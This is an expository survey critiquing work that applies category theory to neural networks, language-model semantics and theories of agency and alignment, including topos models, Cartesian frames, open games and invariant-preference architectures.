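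Grant and Wang used only the 20 most stable directions to retrieve facts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. They compared the results with retrieval from what remains after LEACE, a method for erasing a chosen concept from activations. Across eight models, the 20 directions scored 17.1 percentage points higher on average. On GPT-2, they scored 85.3%, compared with 43.1% for LEACE. But LEACE isn't designed to find stable content, as Grant and Wang acknowledge, so it is a fairly easy baseline to beat.

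The sheaf also contributes little to this result. Every node has the same map P, so once P is applied, the comparison uses only the ordinary graph Laplacian. Grant and Wang prove that this version of their method amounts to computing the covariance of within-pair differences, a standard statistical calculation. Random or identity maps preserved most of the gain. Considering all phrasings of a fact together instead of in separate pairs added another 6.5 points, but a control experiment showed that loops in the graph were not the reason.

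Their experiments on the least stable directions had more surprising results. Removing the coordinates that varied most between paraphrases changed the models' outputs 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as removing other coordinates with matched variability. Removing the least stable directions themselves reduced the models' recall of facts to between 0% and 5%. If these directions encoded only phrasing, removing them should have left recall intact. Either the models need them to retrieve facts, or removing them does so much damage that the test can't separate facts from phrasing.

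Loops matter in a second construction, which links each sentence's activations in one layer to its activations in the next. Two paraphrases and two neighbouring layers form a square. Grant and Wang use these squares to test whether paraphrasing and moving to the next layer give the same result in either order. They fit a rotation between the layers and measure the share of the differences along the edges that does not cancel around the squares. This score is 0 if everything cancels and would average 0.25 for random data.

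With two layers, the score ranged from 0.0001 for Mistral-7B to 0.079 for Llama-2-7B. It was generally higher for models that lose more facts under steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Under steering in random directions, Mistral-7B preserved 39.4% of the facts and Llama-2-7B preserved 4.2%. The rank correlation across six models was 0.90. A score that predicted this loss in advance would be useful, but six models are very few, and the ranking depends on how many layers the calculation includes. With 16 layers, Llama-2-7B scored only 0.028, and Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest score of the five models measured, 0.096, although it preserved 34.3% of the facts.

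## Presheaf and topos semantics for networks and language

The presheaves on a given shape, which include the sheaves, form a category with a logic in which a statement can become true partway through a process. Several researchers have used this logic, or a similar one, to describe what happens inside a neural network or what a piece of text means.

### Truth that depends on the stage

In the category of sets, a statement about an element is either true or false. We can pick out part of a set, such as the even numbers, by labelling each element "true" or "false", and each labelling gives a different part. A topos is a category in which parts of objects can be described in a similar way. It has products and solutions to equations, and for any two objects X and Y, it has an object that plays the role of the set of functions from X to Y. It also has an object Ω of truth values, such that the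 parts of X match the arrows from X to Ω one to one. The category of sets is a topos whose Ω has two members, "true" and "false".

These features give every topos an internal logic, with its own versions of "and", "or", "implies", "for all" and "there exists". The logic is higher-order, meaning it allows statements about all properties or all functions as well as all elements.

In a presheaf topos, truth can depend on the stage. Take the absolute-difference network from the first section, with its input, hidden layer and output as three stages, and ask whether two inputs are equal:

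| Inputs | At the input | At the hidden layer | At the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) and (5, 2) | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| (5, 2) and (4, 1) | Different | Equal | Equal |
| (5, 2) and (2, 5) | Different | Different | Equal |
| (5, 2) and (5, 1) | Different | Different | Different |

Once two values become equal, they stay equal, because a function can't separate them again. "These inputs are equal" therefore has four possible truth values, one for each row. "Not equal" is true at a stage only if the two values never become equal later, which is stricter than ordinary negation. For (5, 2) and (2, 5), neither "equal" nor "not equal" is true at the input, so the rule that every statement is either true or false fails.

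### The layers of a network as stages

Belfiore and Bennequin (2021), in *Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks*, build a topos of this kind for every feed-forward architecture. They assign to each layer the set of its possible activations, and to each connection the function that the weights determine. They reverse the arrows of the diagram so that these functions are the restriction maps of a presheaf. A second presheaf assigns to each layer the set of possible weights between that layer and the output, and its maps drop the weights already used. Together, the two presheaves describe everything the architecture could compute with any weights.

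They add points to the diagram where several layers feed into one, and impose a sheaf condition that requires the data at each meeting point to be exactly the combination of the incoming data. They prove that the diagram then reduces to a finite number of trees joined at their ends, and that the topos is equivalent to the category of ordinary sheaves on a finite space.

For a simple chain of layers, the truth values are the points from which a statement holds, as in the table. Belfiore and Bennequin take this to mean that propositions become more determined towards the output. But Ω depends only on the architecture, so it is the same before and after training. The weights determine which truth value a statement gets, and finding that value requires running the network.

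One of their theorems describes backpropagation as a flow of natural transformations of the weight presheaf, which can't be literally true. In the earlier network with one weight per layer, the presheaf assigns the pair (w, v) to the first layer and v alone to the second, so naturality would require the change in v to depend only on v. But the gradient for v also depends on w. With an input of 1, a target of 5 and v = 3, it is 2 if w = 2 and −2 if w = 1. The naturality square does commute for a single step if the second layer also receives its activation. This is probably the intended reading, because the theorem describes the flow as computed from activations. The proof assumes smooth layers, which excludes ReLU.

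Belfiore and Bennequin mostly study stacks, which attach symmetries to each layer of a network (such as the shifts in a convolutional network), and a formal language built on those stacks. They give conditions under which theories can pass forwards through the network and propositions can pass backwards. They call their definition of semantic information tentative, and describe the text as partly an analysis of existing networks and partly a conjectural framework for better ones.

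*Logical Information Cells I*, a companion paper written with Xavier Giraud, reports experiments on small networks trained on a pointing task. The task was modelled on earlier work on neurons in monkeys, and the actor could be the eye, the hand or both. Some hidden neurons came to represent intermediate propositions, such as "the eye alone, or the eye and hand together". In networks with a second hidden layer, the activations became almost discrete, and a score for how much they revealed about the decision rose with depth. Later layers can't contain information that earlier layers lack, so the rise must reflect how directly the neurons express the information.

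These findings are about trained models, though very small ones. The researchers could have reached the same findings without defining a topos, by tabulating each neuron's activity against a list of propositions.

### Texts and their continuations

A text also has stages, since someone who has read "red ruby" knows more about what comes next than someone who has read only "red". In 2021, Tai-Danae Bradley, John Terilla and Yiannis Vlassopoulos built an enriched category from this idea. Its objects are texts, and the value of the arrow from one text to another is the probability that the first continues as the second.

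Suppose "red" continues as "red ruby" with probability 0.02, and "red ruby" continues as "red ruby ring" with probability 0.1. Composing arrows multiplies their probabilities, so the arrow from "red" to "red ruby ring" has the value 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Taking negative logarithms turns the probabilities into distances of about 3.9 and 2.3, which add up to 6.2. Less likely continuations are farther away, and the distance to a text that can't follow is infinite.

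This approach defines the meaning of a text as its set of continuations, each weighted by its probability. For "red ruby", the weights are 1 for "red ruby" itself, 0.1 for "red ruby ring" and 0 for "blue". Unlike DisCoCat, the approach doesn't need a grammar, because any grammar that matters should show up in the probabilities. The Yoneda lemma guarantees that replacing texts with their meanings loses no information. For example, if "red" continues as "red ruby" with probability 0.02, every continuation of "red ruby" is 0.02 times as likely after "red" as after "red ruby", so comparing the two sets of weights recovers that probability.

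The meanings can also be combined in ways that texts can't. Taking the larger of two weights for each continuation gives a version of "or", and taking the smaller gives a version of "and". Ratios of weights measure how far one meaning implies another. The result is a weighted analogue of a presheaf topos, not strictly a topos, because its truth values are probabilities.

Paraphrases are a problem for this account. "Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of" mean almost the same thing, but their sets of continuations have nothing in common if a continuation must begin with the original text, as in ordinary text generation.

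In 2023, Tian Yu Liu, Matthew Trager and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment that used only the words that come after a prompt. They sampled these continuations from a language model and measured how much the model's probabilities for the same continuations differed between two prompts. Without any further training, this measure agreed well with human judgements of similarity and outperformed comparable methods. It could also handle one-way relations such as entailment, which a symmetric distance between vectors can't represent. The experiment is good evidence that continuations capture much of what a text means. But the team traced that idea to linguistics and automata theory, and their method doesn't use the enriched category's composition rule, so its success supports the idea more than the categorical framework.

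Bradley and Juan Pablo Vigneaux (2025) applied magnitude, a kind of effective size for enriched categories, to the texts that a language model can generate. They raise every probability to a power t, which is a scale parameter. The magnitude is the number of texts minus the sum of the rescaled probabilities of all single-token steps. If a prompt has two equally likely one-token answers, there are three texts (the prompt alone and the prompt with each answer), so the magnitude is 3 − 2 × 0.5ᵗ. At t = 1 this is 2, the number of finished outputs, and its rate of change is about 0.69, the entropy of a fair coin toss in natural units.

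In general, the rate of change at t = 1 is the sum of the entropies of the next-token distributions after every unfinished text. This theorem precisely connects a categorical quantity to information theory, but the sum gives rare and common texts equal weight. Suppose a model answers "yes" 99% of the time and "no" 1% of the time, and two endings are equally likely after "no". The entropies add up to 1.08 bits, while the uncertainty about the finished answer is only 0.09 bits. The theorem holds for any next-token probabilities, whether or not the model has been trained. Computing the full sum for a real model is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

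### Do transformers need a topos?

Villani and McBurney (2024), in *The Topos of Transformer Networks*, use topos theory to argue that transformers differ in kind from earlier networks. Their argument has six steps:

1. A network built from linear maps and ReLU computes a piecewise-linear function, meaning that it divides its inputs into regions and uses one linear formula in each.
2. These functions form a category, **PL**, which is a pretopos. A pretopos supports part of the logic of a topos but may lack objects of functions.
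3. Self-attention first uses its input to choose the weights of a layer, then applies that layer to the same input.
4. The first of these operations outputs a function, so it needs an object of functions.
5. The presheaves on **PL** form a topos, which has such objects, and a transformer is an arrow in it.
6. A pretopos has a first-order internal logic, while a topos has a higher-order one, so transformers are "higher-order reasoners".

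The first step gives a useful description of small ReLU networks. For example, it describes the absolute-difference network in two statements: the output is x₁ − x₂ if x₁ > x₂, and x₂ − x₁ otherwise. But 50 neurons can have up to about 10¹⁵ activity patterns, so the list of statements soon becomes too long to read.

The third step is correct, but it distinguishes the two kinds of network less than it seems to. In Villani and McBurney's own analysis, a ReLU layer also uses its input to select a linear map and then applies that map. It selects from a finite list, whereas attention can produce a different map for every input.

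Attention also does not need a special object of functions. Its weights form a matrix, which is a point in an ordinary space, and applying them is matrix multiplication. Computing the weights and applying them are both ordinary arrows in a category of continuous functions. Attention falls outside **PL** because it multiplies parts of the input together and uses an exponential. A feed-forward network with a smooth activation function also falls outside **PL**, although it has no attention.

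The fifth step has a more serious problem. By the Yoneda lemma, passing from **PL** to its presheaves adds new objects but no new arrows between the old ones. Every arrow from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ in the topos is still piecewise linear, so attention can't be one of them. The proof avoids this by replacing the space of choices with a constant presheaf, which is in effect a bare set of points. Any function from such a set is an arrow, even one that picks a layer at random for each point, so we learn almost nothing about transformers from their membership in the topos. Villani and McBurney also don't prove that transformers need the topos. They write only that the decomposition "suggests" it.

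Even if the first five steps held, the conclusion about reasoning would not follow. The internal logic belongs to the whole category and determines what a mathematician can express about its objects. Computing one of its arrows is not the same as making a deduction. ReLU networks are arrows in the larger topos too, so by the same test they would also be higher-order reasoners. (The abstract calls the logic of the simpler networks first-order, while a later section calls it propositional.)

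The argument also depends on representing functions exactly. Within a bounded region, ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. For example, ten straight line segments can match x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025, and a hundred can match it to within 0.000025. So a difference in logic that disappears once any error is allowed, however small, can't explain a large difference in behaviour.

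A ReLU network that approximates a transformer might be far too large to build, or training might never find it. This could explain much of the transformer's success, but the type of internal logic doesn't measure a network's size or how easy it is to train. Villani and McBurney report no experiments, but they suggest building other layers whose weights depend on the input and testing whether these improve performance. That experiment is sensible and doesn't depend on the topos argument.

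### Horns, limits and submodels

Sridhar Mahadevan proposes much broader categorical foundations for AI. His *GAIA*, which he calls a preliminary draft of a book, replaces the sequence of modules in a network with a simplicial set, the kind of shape that UMAP's theory uses. He compares each simplex to a manager who receives updates from above and passes instructions to the units below.

Learning then means filling in the missing side of a triangle. If the known sides run from A to B and from B to C, the missing side is their composite, and backpropagation can train this chain. *GAIA* also considers harder cases, in which the known sides run from A to B and from A to C and the missing side runs from B to C. For example, a language model might write two programs from the same description, and the task would be to find a function that turns the first into the second.

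Such a function need not exist. Suppose the network from A to B outputs the absolute difference of two numbers, and the one from A to C leaves its input unchanged. The missing function from B to C would have to recover (5, 2) from the output 3, but (2, 5) also gives 3. *GAIA* points out that every gap can be filled if the simplicial set is a Kan complex, because arrows can then be reversed. But networks routinely discard information, so this condition assumes that the difficulty does not arise. The draft has no chapter on experiments.

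*Topos Causal Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) applies topos theory to cause and effect. Mahadevan treats a causal model as a function from background variables to the variables they determine. His main claims are that these models form a topos with all limits and colimits, and that the truth values of this topos can describe interventions. Its internal logic would then allow causal statements to have "degrees of truth" beyond true and false.

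Mahadevan describes limits and colimits as solutions to a diagram of causal models, or as approximations to it. But the existence of a limit or colimit doesn't show that it is a good solution or approximation. For example, the limit of two models with no arrows between them is the pair of models side by side, even if they contradict each other. He proposes using natural transformations to measure the quality of an approximation.

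The treatment of interventions depends on what counts as an arrow between models. One standard topos has functions as objects and commuting squares as arrows. In this topos, a model where A copies the result U of a coin toss is a function that sends heads to heads and tails to tails. Forcing A to be heads gives a function that sends both results to heads. This new function is not a subobject of the original, because a subobject must fit inside the original through one-to-one maps, and the original sends heads and tails to different values. The causal "submodel" that results from an intervention is therefore not automatically a subobject.

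Mahadevan says he isn't offering an algorithm for discovering causes or a method for a particular type of data. He extends the programme to language models in *Topos Theory for Generative AI and LLMs* (2025).

### Networks as models of a formal theory

*Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors* (Pugh, Grundy and colleagues, 2026) uses less logic than a topos provides and proves a more exact result. Coherent logic builds formulas from "and", "or" and "there exists", and its axioms have the form "if this formula holds, so does that one". A coherent category is one in which theories with such axioms can be interpreted.

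Pugh and colleagues define a theory for each architecture of dense layers. The theory contains complete addition and multiplication tables for floating-point numbers, a table for the activation function, and an unspecified constant for each weight and bias. A model of the theory, in the logician's sense, assigns a value to every constant, so the models are exactly the networks with that architecture. The main theorem also gives a functor that sends each network to the full dataset of its inputs and outputs.

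Extra axioms can describe sparse and convolutional networks by fixing weights or tying them together. The two equations that the earlier layer had to satisfy to commute with a swap are axioms of this kind.

The theorem applies to the floating-point arithmetic that programs use, whereas most theories of neural networks assume exact real numbers. The order of operations can change a floating-point sum, so a proof about real numbers doesn't automatically apply to the program that runs. Pugh and colleagues chose floating-point numbers partly because their construction requires a finite set of numbers. Even with 8-bit numbers, each operation needs a table of 65,536 entries.

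They concede that readers who know formal logic will find it obvious that a theory can describe any precisely specified learning algorithm. They give an explicit way to build such a theory for these networks, so their contribution is mainly a restatement. They don't examine any trained networks, and random weights satisfy the theory as well as trained weights do.

Pugh and colleagues also hope to describe training. They interpret an architecture as a hypothesis about the data, and training as a search for the version of the data that best fits the hypothesis. Earlier work expressed error minimisation as a Kan extension. That requires arrows that indicate when one model is a better approximation than another, but the setting Pugh and colleagues use has only reversible arrows between models. They leave this problem open.

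### Do language models ground their symbols?

In 1990, Stevan Harnad formulated the symbol grounding problem, which is the problem of explaining how symbols come to refer to things in the world and not only to other symbols. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent this problem without solving it. Their analysis uses the category of relations, whose arrows can send one element to several others or to none.

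Floridi and colleagues compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults written sources and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets the text it produces. The model's answer is sound if every claim in it also appears on the human route. In their example, the question is about the main inputs to photosynthesis, and the human route gives light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" contains a hallucination.

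This definition separates hallucination from falsehood. A model that repeats an error in its sources is sound. Klarna's customer-service chatbot is unsound if it correctly answers a question about Python, because the company's documents don't cover programming. Refusing to answer always counts as sound, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

The most useful categorical step deals with ambiguous prompts. Suppose two people send the same prompt asking for the capital of Georgia, but one means the country and should get Tbilisi, while the other means the American state and should get Atlanta. A right Kan extension keeps only the claims that are correct for everyone who might have written the prompt, which in this case leaves none. Floridi and colleagues prove that an answer is sound if it stays within these claims. If no two situations lead to the same prompt, they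 also prove that every sound answer stays within them. The proof uses only sets and their intersections, but it explains why a model may need the user to clarify a prompt.

None of this establishes the conclusion about grounding. Floridi and colleagues assume the difference between people and the model by including an arrow in the diagram for a person's direct experience of the world and none for the model's. They also judge the model's answers against a human route that goes through written sources and doesn't include direct experience.

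Their conclusion therefore rests on the philosophical argument. People learn what "snow" means by seeing and touching snow, by acting on things, and by having to justify what they say to others. A language model learns from text by people who had already learned meanings this way. On this view, the model has learned that people say Paris is the capital of France, and its readers connect the name to the city.

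Floridi and colleagues consider two objections. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning can come from its relations to other concepts, and that language models capture these relations. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that some of a model's internal states may come to refer to things in the world, through training on human feedback or, in limited domains, through text alone. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such connection to the world is derivative, because it depends on people who have already grounded the words.

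Much human reference is derivative too, which is a problem for this reply. Someone who has never been to Paris can still refer to it, and Floridi and colleagues count reading other people's documents as one way people ground the name. They can answer that such a reader has plenty of other experience, for instance of cities and maps, which a model trained only on text lacks. The dispute is then about how much direct experience a system needs before borrowed reference counts as its own, which the diagram doesn't settle.

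Evidence from trained models could bear on the question, for example if researchers found internal states that vary with facts about the world and control the model's output. The framework cannot take such evidence into account because it treats each trained model as a single point in a space of possible models. Floridi and colleagues chose this level of description to leave out the statistical details of the architecture.

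## Category theory in theories of agency and alignment

Alignment research needs a way to describe agents, but it isn't always clear where an agent ends. A company acts as one agent when it signs a contract, but its departments and employees also make choices. For a sales representative, the rest of the company is part of the environment. Several researchers have used category theory to work out how descriptions of agents at these different levels fit together.

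### Choices, environments and worlds

An agent is usually modeled as something that receives inputs from its environment and returns outputs. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) objects that this model fixes the boundary between agent and environment in advance and gives no way to switch to a different one. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a simpler object called a Cartesian frame, which consists of a set A of choices open to the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a world a·e to each choice a and environment e.

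The main example in Garrabrant's slides, *Cartesian Frames* (2020), is a person who decides whether to carry an umbrella:

```
                 rain    sun
umbrella          ur      us
no umbrella       nr      ns
```

A property of the world is a set S of worlds. "It rains", for example, is the set containing ur and nr. Garrabrant defines four things an agent may be able to do with a property:

- It can ensure S if some row of the table lies entirely inside S.
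- It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can observe S if, for any two choices a₀ and a₁, it also has a choice that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever the result is outside S.

The walker controls whether there is an umbrella but can't observe the rain. Observing it would require a choice that brings the umbrella if it rains and leaves it at home if it doesn't. Adding that choice and its opposite gives the frame of a walker who knows the weather:

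```
                          rain    sun
umbrella                   ur      us
no umbrella                nr      ns
umbrella only in rain      ur      ns
umbrella only in sun       nr      us
```

This walker can observe the rain and also controls a further property, whether the umbrella matches the weather.

The definitions sometimes have odd consequences. Suppose that in a third environment a meteor strikes before the walker is born, so every choice there leads to the same world, m. Every row then contains m, so no property can have one row entirely inside it and another entirely outside it, and the walker controls nothing. Yet the walker can "observe" the meteor, because any plan that depends on whether it strikes works trivially when no choice makes a difference in the case where it does.

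### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

Garrabrant proves that if E is not empty, no property is both controllable and observable. Suppose S were both, and pick any environment e. The agent can prevent S, so some choice a₀ gives a world outside S in e. The agent can also ensure S, so some choice a₁ gives a world inside S in e. Because S is observable, there is a choice a that copies a₀ if the result is in S and a₁ if it isn't. If a·e is in S, it equals a₀·e, which is outside S, and if a·e is outside S, it equals a₁·e, which is inside S, so both cases are contradictory.

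An agent that could choose any world would therefore observe nothing beyond what is true in every world. Observing a fact here means making one's choices depend on it, not looking at it, and an agent cannot make a choice depend on a fact that the same choice determines. Garrabrant sees a hint of time in this, since whatever an agent observes must be settled before the agent acts.

The proof uses only sets and a distinction between two cases. It does not depend on maps between frames, so the theorem is not a contribution of category theory.

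### What the maps between frames add

A morphism from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F back to E, such that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f

for every a in A and f in F. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, call this the adjointness condition. Like an adjunction, it equates something computed on one side with something computed on the other. Mathematicians already knew these objects and maps as Chu spaces.

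A morphism from one frame to another lets the first frame's agent act in the second frame's environment, so the second agent is at least as strong as the first. The uninformed walker's frame has a morphism to the informed walker's that leaves every choice and every kind of weather unchanged. No morphism goes in the other direction. Because the worlds record the weather, h would have to send rain to rain and sun to sun, and the uninformed walker has no row that matches "umbrella only in rain".

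Maps between frames let Garrabrant use standard constructions from category theory. In the sum of two frames, the agent may use any choice from either frame. In the product, the environment decides which frame applies, so the agent needs a choice ready for each. If it always rains in one frame and is always sunny in the other, their product has four choices, each pairing a plan for rain with a plan for sun. This is exactly the frame of the walker who knows the weather. Observation can therefore be derived from a general construction whose definition doesn't mention weather or knowledge.

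Category theory also supplies ways to ignore differences that don't matter. Garrabrant and colleagues count two frames as equivalent if they are the same after we delete duplicate rows and columns. They also use a functor to replace detailed worlds with coarser ones. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether the walker gets wet:

| Choice | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Dry | Dry |
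| No umbrella | Wet | Dry |
| Umbrella only in rain | Dry | Dry |
| Umbrella only in sun | Wet | Dry |

The last two rows duplicate the first two. Once we delete them, the informed walker has the same frame as the uninformed one. Knowing the weather mattered in the detailed description but not here, because always carrying an umbrella keeps the walker just as dry.

The most distinctive construction is the subagent. Let ⊥ be the frame whose agent picks the world directly and whose environment has only one state. A morphism from a frame C to ⊥ amounts to picking one state e of C's environment, since it sends each choice a to the world a·e. Garrabrant and colleagues call C a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ splits into a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. In any situation C's agent may face, its choice then helps determine what D's agent does.

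There are two basic ways to be a subagent. An agent that commits to fewer options is an additive subagent of its earlier self, like a driver who rules out the country road, leaving the seaside route and the highway. A member of a team is a multiplicative subagent of the team, and the other members' choices become part of its environment. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, compares this relation to that between a football player and the team. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation combines the two kinds. For example, a company might commit to opening a shop in Paris, and a manager might then make some of the remaining decisions.

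This unification is useful because commitments and team membership have no obvious connection. It gives exact statements about overlapping agents, which ordinary game theory handles badly. But it describes only what agents could do. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities over environments for later, and without them the framework can't express that an agent maximises expected utility.

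Frames also don't show whether something is an agent. Any function of two inputs is a Cartesian frame, including the addition of two numbers, and swapping A and E gives another frame in which the weather is the agent. To apply the framework to a trained model, alignment researchers have to decide what counts as a choice, an environment and a world, which is most of what they would like to learn from the model.

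### From frames to factored sets

Garrabrant published *Finite Factored Sets* in May 2021, seven months after his first post on Cartesian frames. He discussed it the following month in the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). The new theory starts with a set of worlds and a set of questions, called factors, chosen so that every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. It needs only sets and partitions, which divide a set into non-overlapping parts, so a reader can learn it without any category theory.

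For the four umbrella worlds, "Is there an umbrella?" and "Is it raining?" are suitable factors. A question's history is the smallest set of factors that settles its answer. The history of "Does the umbrella match the weather?" contains both factors, while the history of "Is it raining?" contains only that question. Garrabrant counts one question as earlier than another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, so the question about rain is earlier than the question about the match.

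But "Is there an umbrella?" and "Does it match?" would also work as factors, because their answers together reveal the weather. The match would then come before the rain. Data can help us choose between the two sets of factors, because factors should be independent. Suppose it rains on a quarter of days, and the walker carries an umbrella on a quarter of days at random. The umbrella matches the weather on 62.5% of all days but on only 25% of the days with an umbrella. The factors in the second choice therefore aren't independent, so that choice doesn't fit.

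Factored sets add the probabilities that Cartesian frames lacked and derive an order in time from those probabilities. This serves an aim Garrabrant had already stated for frames, which was to derive notions such as time instead of assuming them.

### The converse Lawvere problem

An environment made of other agents is harder to describe than the weather, because those agents may be trying to predict the choices of the agent they face. Suppose X is a collection of agents, each of which cooperates with any given opponent with some probability. Each agent's policy is then a function from X to the numbers between 0 and 1. Ideally, every possible policy would belong to some agent in X, because otherwise the theory rules out some policies regardless of their merits.

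If agents can only cooperate or refuse, this is impossible. An agent could have the policy "do the opposite of what my opponent does when it meets a copy of itself". If that agent met its own copy, it would have to do the opposite of what it does.

Letting agents randomize avoids this problem. The corresponding policy is to cooperate with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability that the opponent cooperates with its copy. An agent with this policy can cooperate with its copy half the time without contradiction, because p = ½ solves p = 1 − p.

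In 1969, Lawvere proved the general result behind both cases. Suppose some map sends X onto the set of all functions from X to Y, so that every such function belongs to some member of X. Then every function t from Y to itself has a fixed point, a value that t leaves unchanged. To prove this, treat the members of X as agents and the functions from X to Y as their policies. One policy looks at what each opponent does against itself and applies t to the answer. Some agent has this policy, and what that agent does against itself is a fixed point of t. The theorem holds in a wide class of categories, with arrows in place of functions.

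The interval from 0 to 1 fails the test if we allow every function, since the function that sends numbers below ½ to 1 and all others to 0 has no fixed point. It passes if we allow only continuous functions, because the graph of any continuous function from the interval to itself meets the diagonal. Passing is necessary, but Lawvere's theorem doesn't show that it is sufficient. In 2018, Garrabrant posed the open problem of whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map onto the space of all continuous functions from X to the interval.

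The familiar candidates fail:

- A finite X has finitely many agents but infinitely many policies.
- In an infinite space of separate points, every function is continuous, so the function without a fixed point rules it out.
- If X is infinite and compact, like the interval itself, any continuous image of X is compact too. But the space of policies is not compact, since it contains an endless list of policies that each differ from all the others by 1 for some opponent. (This argument assumes that distinct points of X have separate neighbourhoods.)
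- Dana Scott built spaces that match their own function spaces, as models of programs that take programs as input. They contain an "undefined" point that lies so close to every other point that a continuous function to the interval must be constant. Every policy would then treat all opponents alike.

These failures don't settle the question, because much stranger spaces exist. The question was open when Garrabrant posed it, so a theory of agents that relies on a positive answer needs to prove that answer.

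A positive answer would show that such a collection of agents can exist, but not how to build one or whether its members would cooperate. Requiring continuity also excludes any policy that changes abruptly when the opponent changes slightly. For some purposes, researchers can avoid the problem by using reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015. These oracles let randomised programs query one another's outputs, and they answer at random where a definite answer would be contradictory. Programs with such an oracle can model each other well enough to reach the equilibria of ordinary game theory, although they can't carry out every continuous policy.

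Category theory contributes the general form of the diagonal argument here, which shows exactly what kind of action space could avoid the contradiction, and the rest of the problem is topological.

### Open games and what composes

Open games also describe agents that respond to one another, but they include payoffs. Jules Hedges introduced them in his 2016 doctoral thesis and developed them with Neil Ghani, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn. An open game is a fragment of a game that connects to other fragments, in sequence or side by side, and can be drawn as a box in a string diagram.

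Information about earlier moves enters the box, and the players' own moves leave it. Payoffs travel the other way, from later events back to the decisions that led to them. The lenses that describe gradient-based training have the same two-way structure. An open game also has a set of strategies and a rule that identifies the best replies in any context. A context consists of what has already happened and the payoff that each move would eventually bring.

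Suppose an investor can keep $10 or hand it to a trustee, in whose hands it grows to $30. The trustee can then return $15 or keep everything. The table gives the investor's payoff, then the trustee's:

| | Trustee's plan: return $15 | Trustee's plan: keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| Investor hands over the money | 15, 15 | 0, 30 |
| Investor keeps the money | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |

We can describe each person's decision as a separate open game and connect the two. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the composite game if each is a best reply in the context that the other creates. Handing over the money is the investor's best reply if the trustee plans to return $15, but the trustee would do better to keep everything. In the only equilibrium, the investor keeps the money and the trustee plans to keep everything.

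The games compose, and so do their rules for best replies. This is an achievement because equilibrium is usually a property of a whole game. But we can't label the investor's half "trusting" or "cautious" on its own and combine it with a label for the trustee's half, because the investor's best reply depends on the trustee. Combining best replies also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. When each person makes the best reply to the other, both end up worse off than if the investor had handed over the money and the trustee had returned half.

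This is a problem for certifying AI agents one at a time. When agents are composed, a guarantee that one of them responds well to its context holds only relative to that context, which includes the other agents. An engineer who connects two certified agents still has to check how each affects the other's incentives.

The original definition also allows equilibria that depend on empty threats, because it evaluates a player's strategy only at the point that play actually reaches. If a buyer threatens to walk away from any price above $3 and the seller therefore charges $3, the buyer never has to carry out the threat. Excluding such equilibria requires a stricter definition that evaluates strategies after every possible history.

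Hedges, Zahn and others used the theory to write Haskell software that assembles a game from its parts and checks whether proposed strategies are in equilibrium. A user can replace one part, such as an auction's payment rule, without rewriting the rest. The user still has to propose the strategies, and finding an equilibrium in a large game can be very difficult.

Categorical cybernetics, which Hedges and others proposed in 2021, extends this approach to any system with a controller. It separates the environment, which is a parametric lens, from the controller, which attaches to the lens's parameter wire as the optimiser did in Cruttwell and colleagues' account of training. In a game, the controller is a player who chooses a strategy, and one player can control several decisions at once. The framework describes learning and strategic choice in the same terms, but gradient descent on a single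 loss function and several players with competing goals can still lead to very different results.

### Preferences built into an architecture

In *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (CyberCat Institute, 2024), Hedges responded to categorical deep learning by suggesting that this work be used for AI safety. He proposed architectures that would guarantee that a system acts on preferences its designer chose, whatever it learns, just as a convolution respects shifts whatever its weights. He presented this as a first line of defence alongside supervision and interpretability.

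He only hinted at the mathematics. Symmetries describe a network's input, whereas preferences concern its output, so he suspected that preferences would call for coalgebras instead of algebras. He wanted to begin by studying how the preferences that actions optimise relate to the loss that training optimises.

The simplest design of this kind would combine a learned model that predicts the outcome of each available action with a fixed rule that picks the action whose predicted outcome the designer ranks highest. The architecture guarantees that the system follows the designer's preferences among predicted outcomes, but the predictions can be wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot ranks every outcome in which nobody gets hurt above every outcome in which somebody does. If its model has learned to ignore people in dark clothing, the robot could drive into one of them while still following that ranking,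 because the model predicted that nobody would be hurt.

Hedges recognised this problem and wrote that invariant preferences could be only as safe as the agent's model of the world is accurate. He also worried that an agent might deceive itself for long-term gain. One response is for people to build the world model themselves, and the plans for Britain's Safeguarded AI programme include this. Hedges was more hopeful about using reinforcement learning to learn a model with provable accuracy, but thought either approach would need invariant preferences.

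A preference for certain states of the world is harder to guarantee than a symmetry. Equivariance is a property of a function, so we can check it from a layer's equations. A preference also involves the world, and no constraint on the weights can guarantee how the world will respond.

Hedges described the post as a pitch for an unfunded project. The post doesn't test the proposal, formally define an invariant preference, or describe a network that has one.

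### General frameworks for AI agents

Broader frameworks appeared in 2026, and the machine learning conference ICML hosted a tutorial on categories for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A framework that covers every kind of agent could still be useful if it distinguished between real systems, for instance by proving that one deployed agent has a safety property that another lacks.

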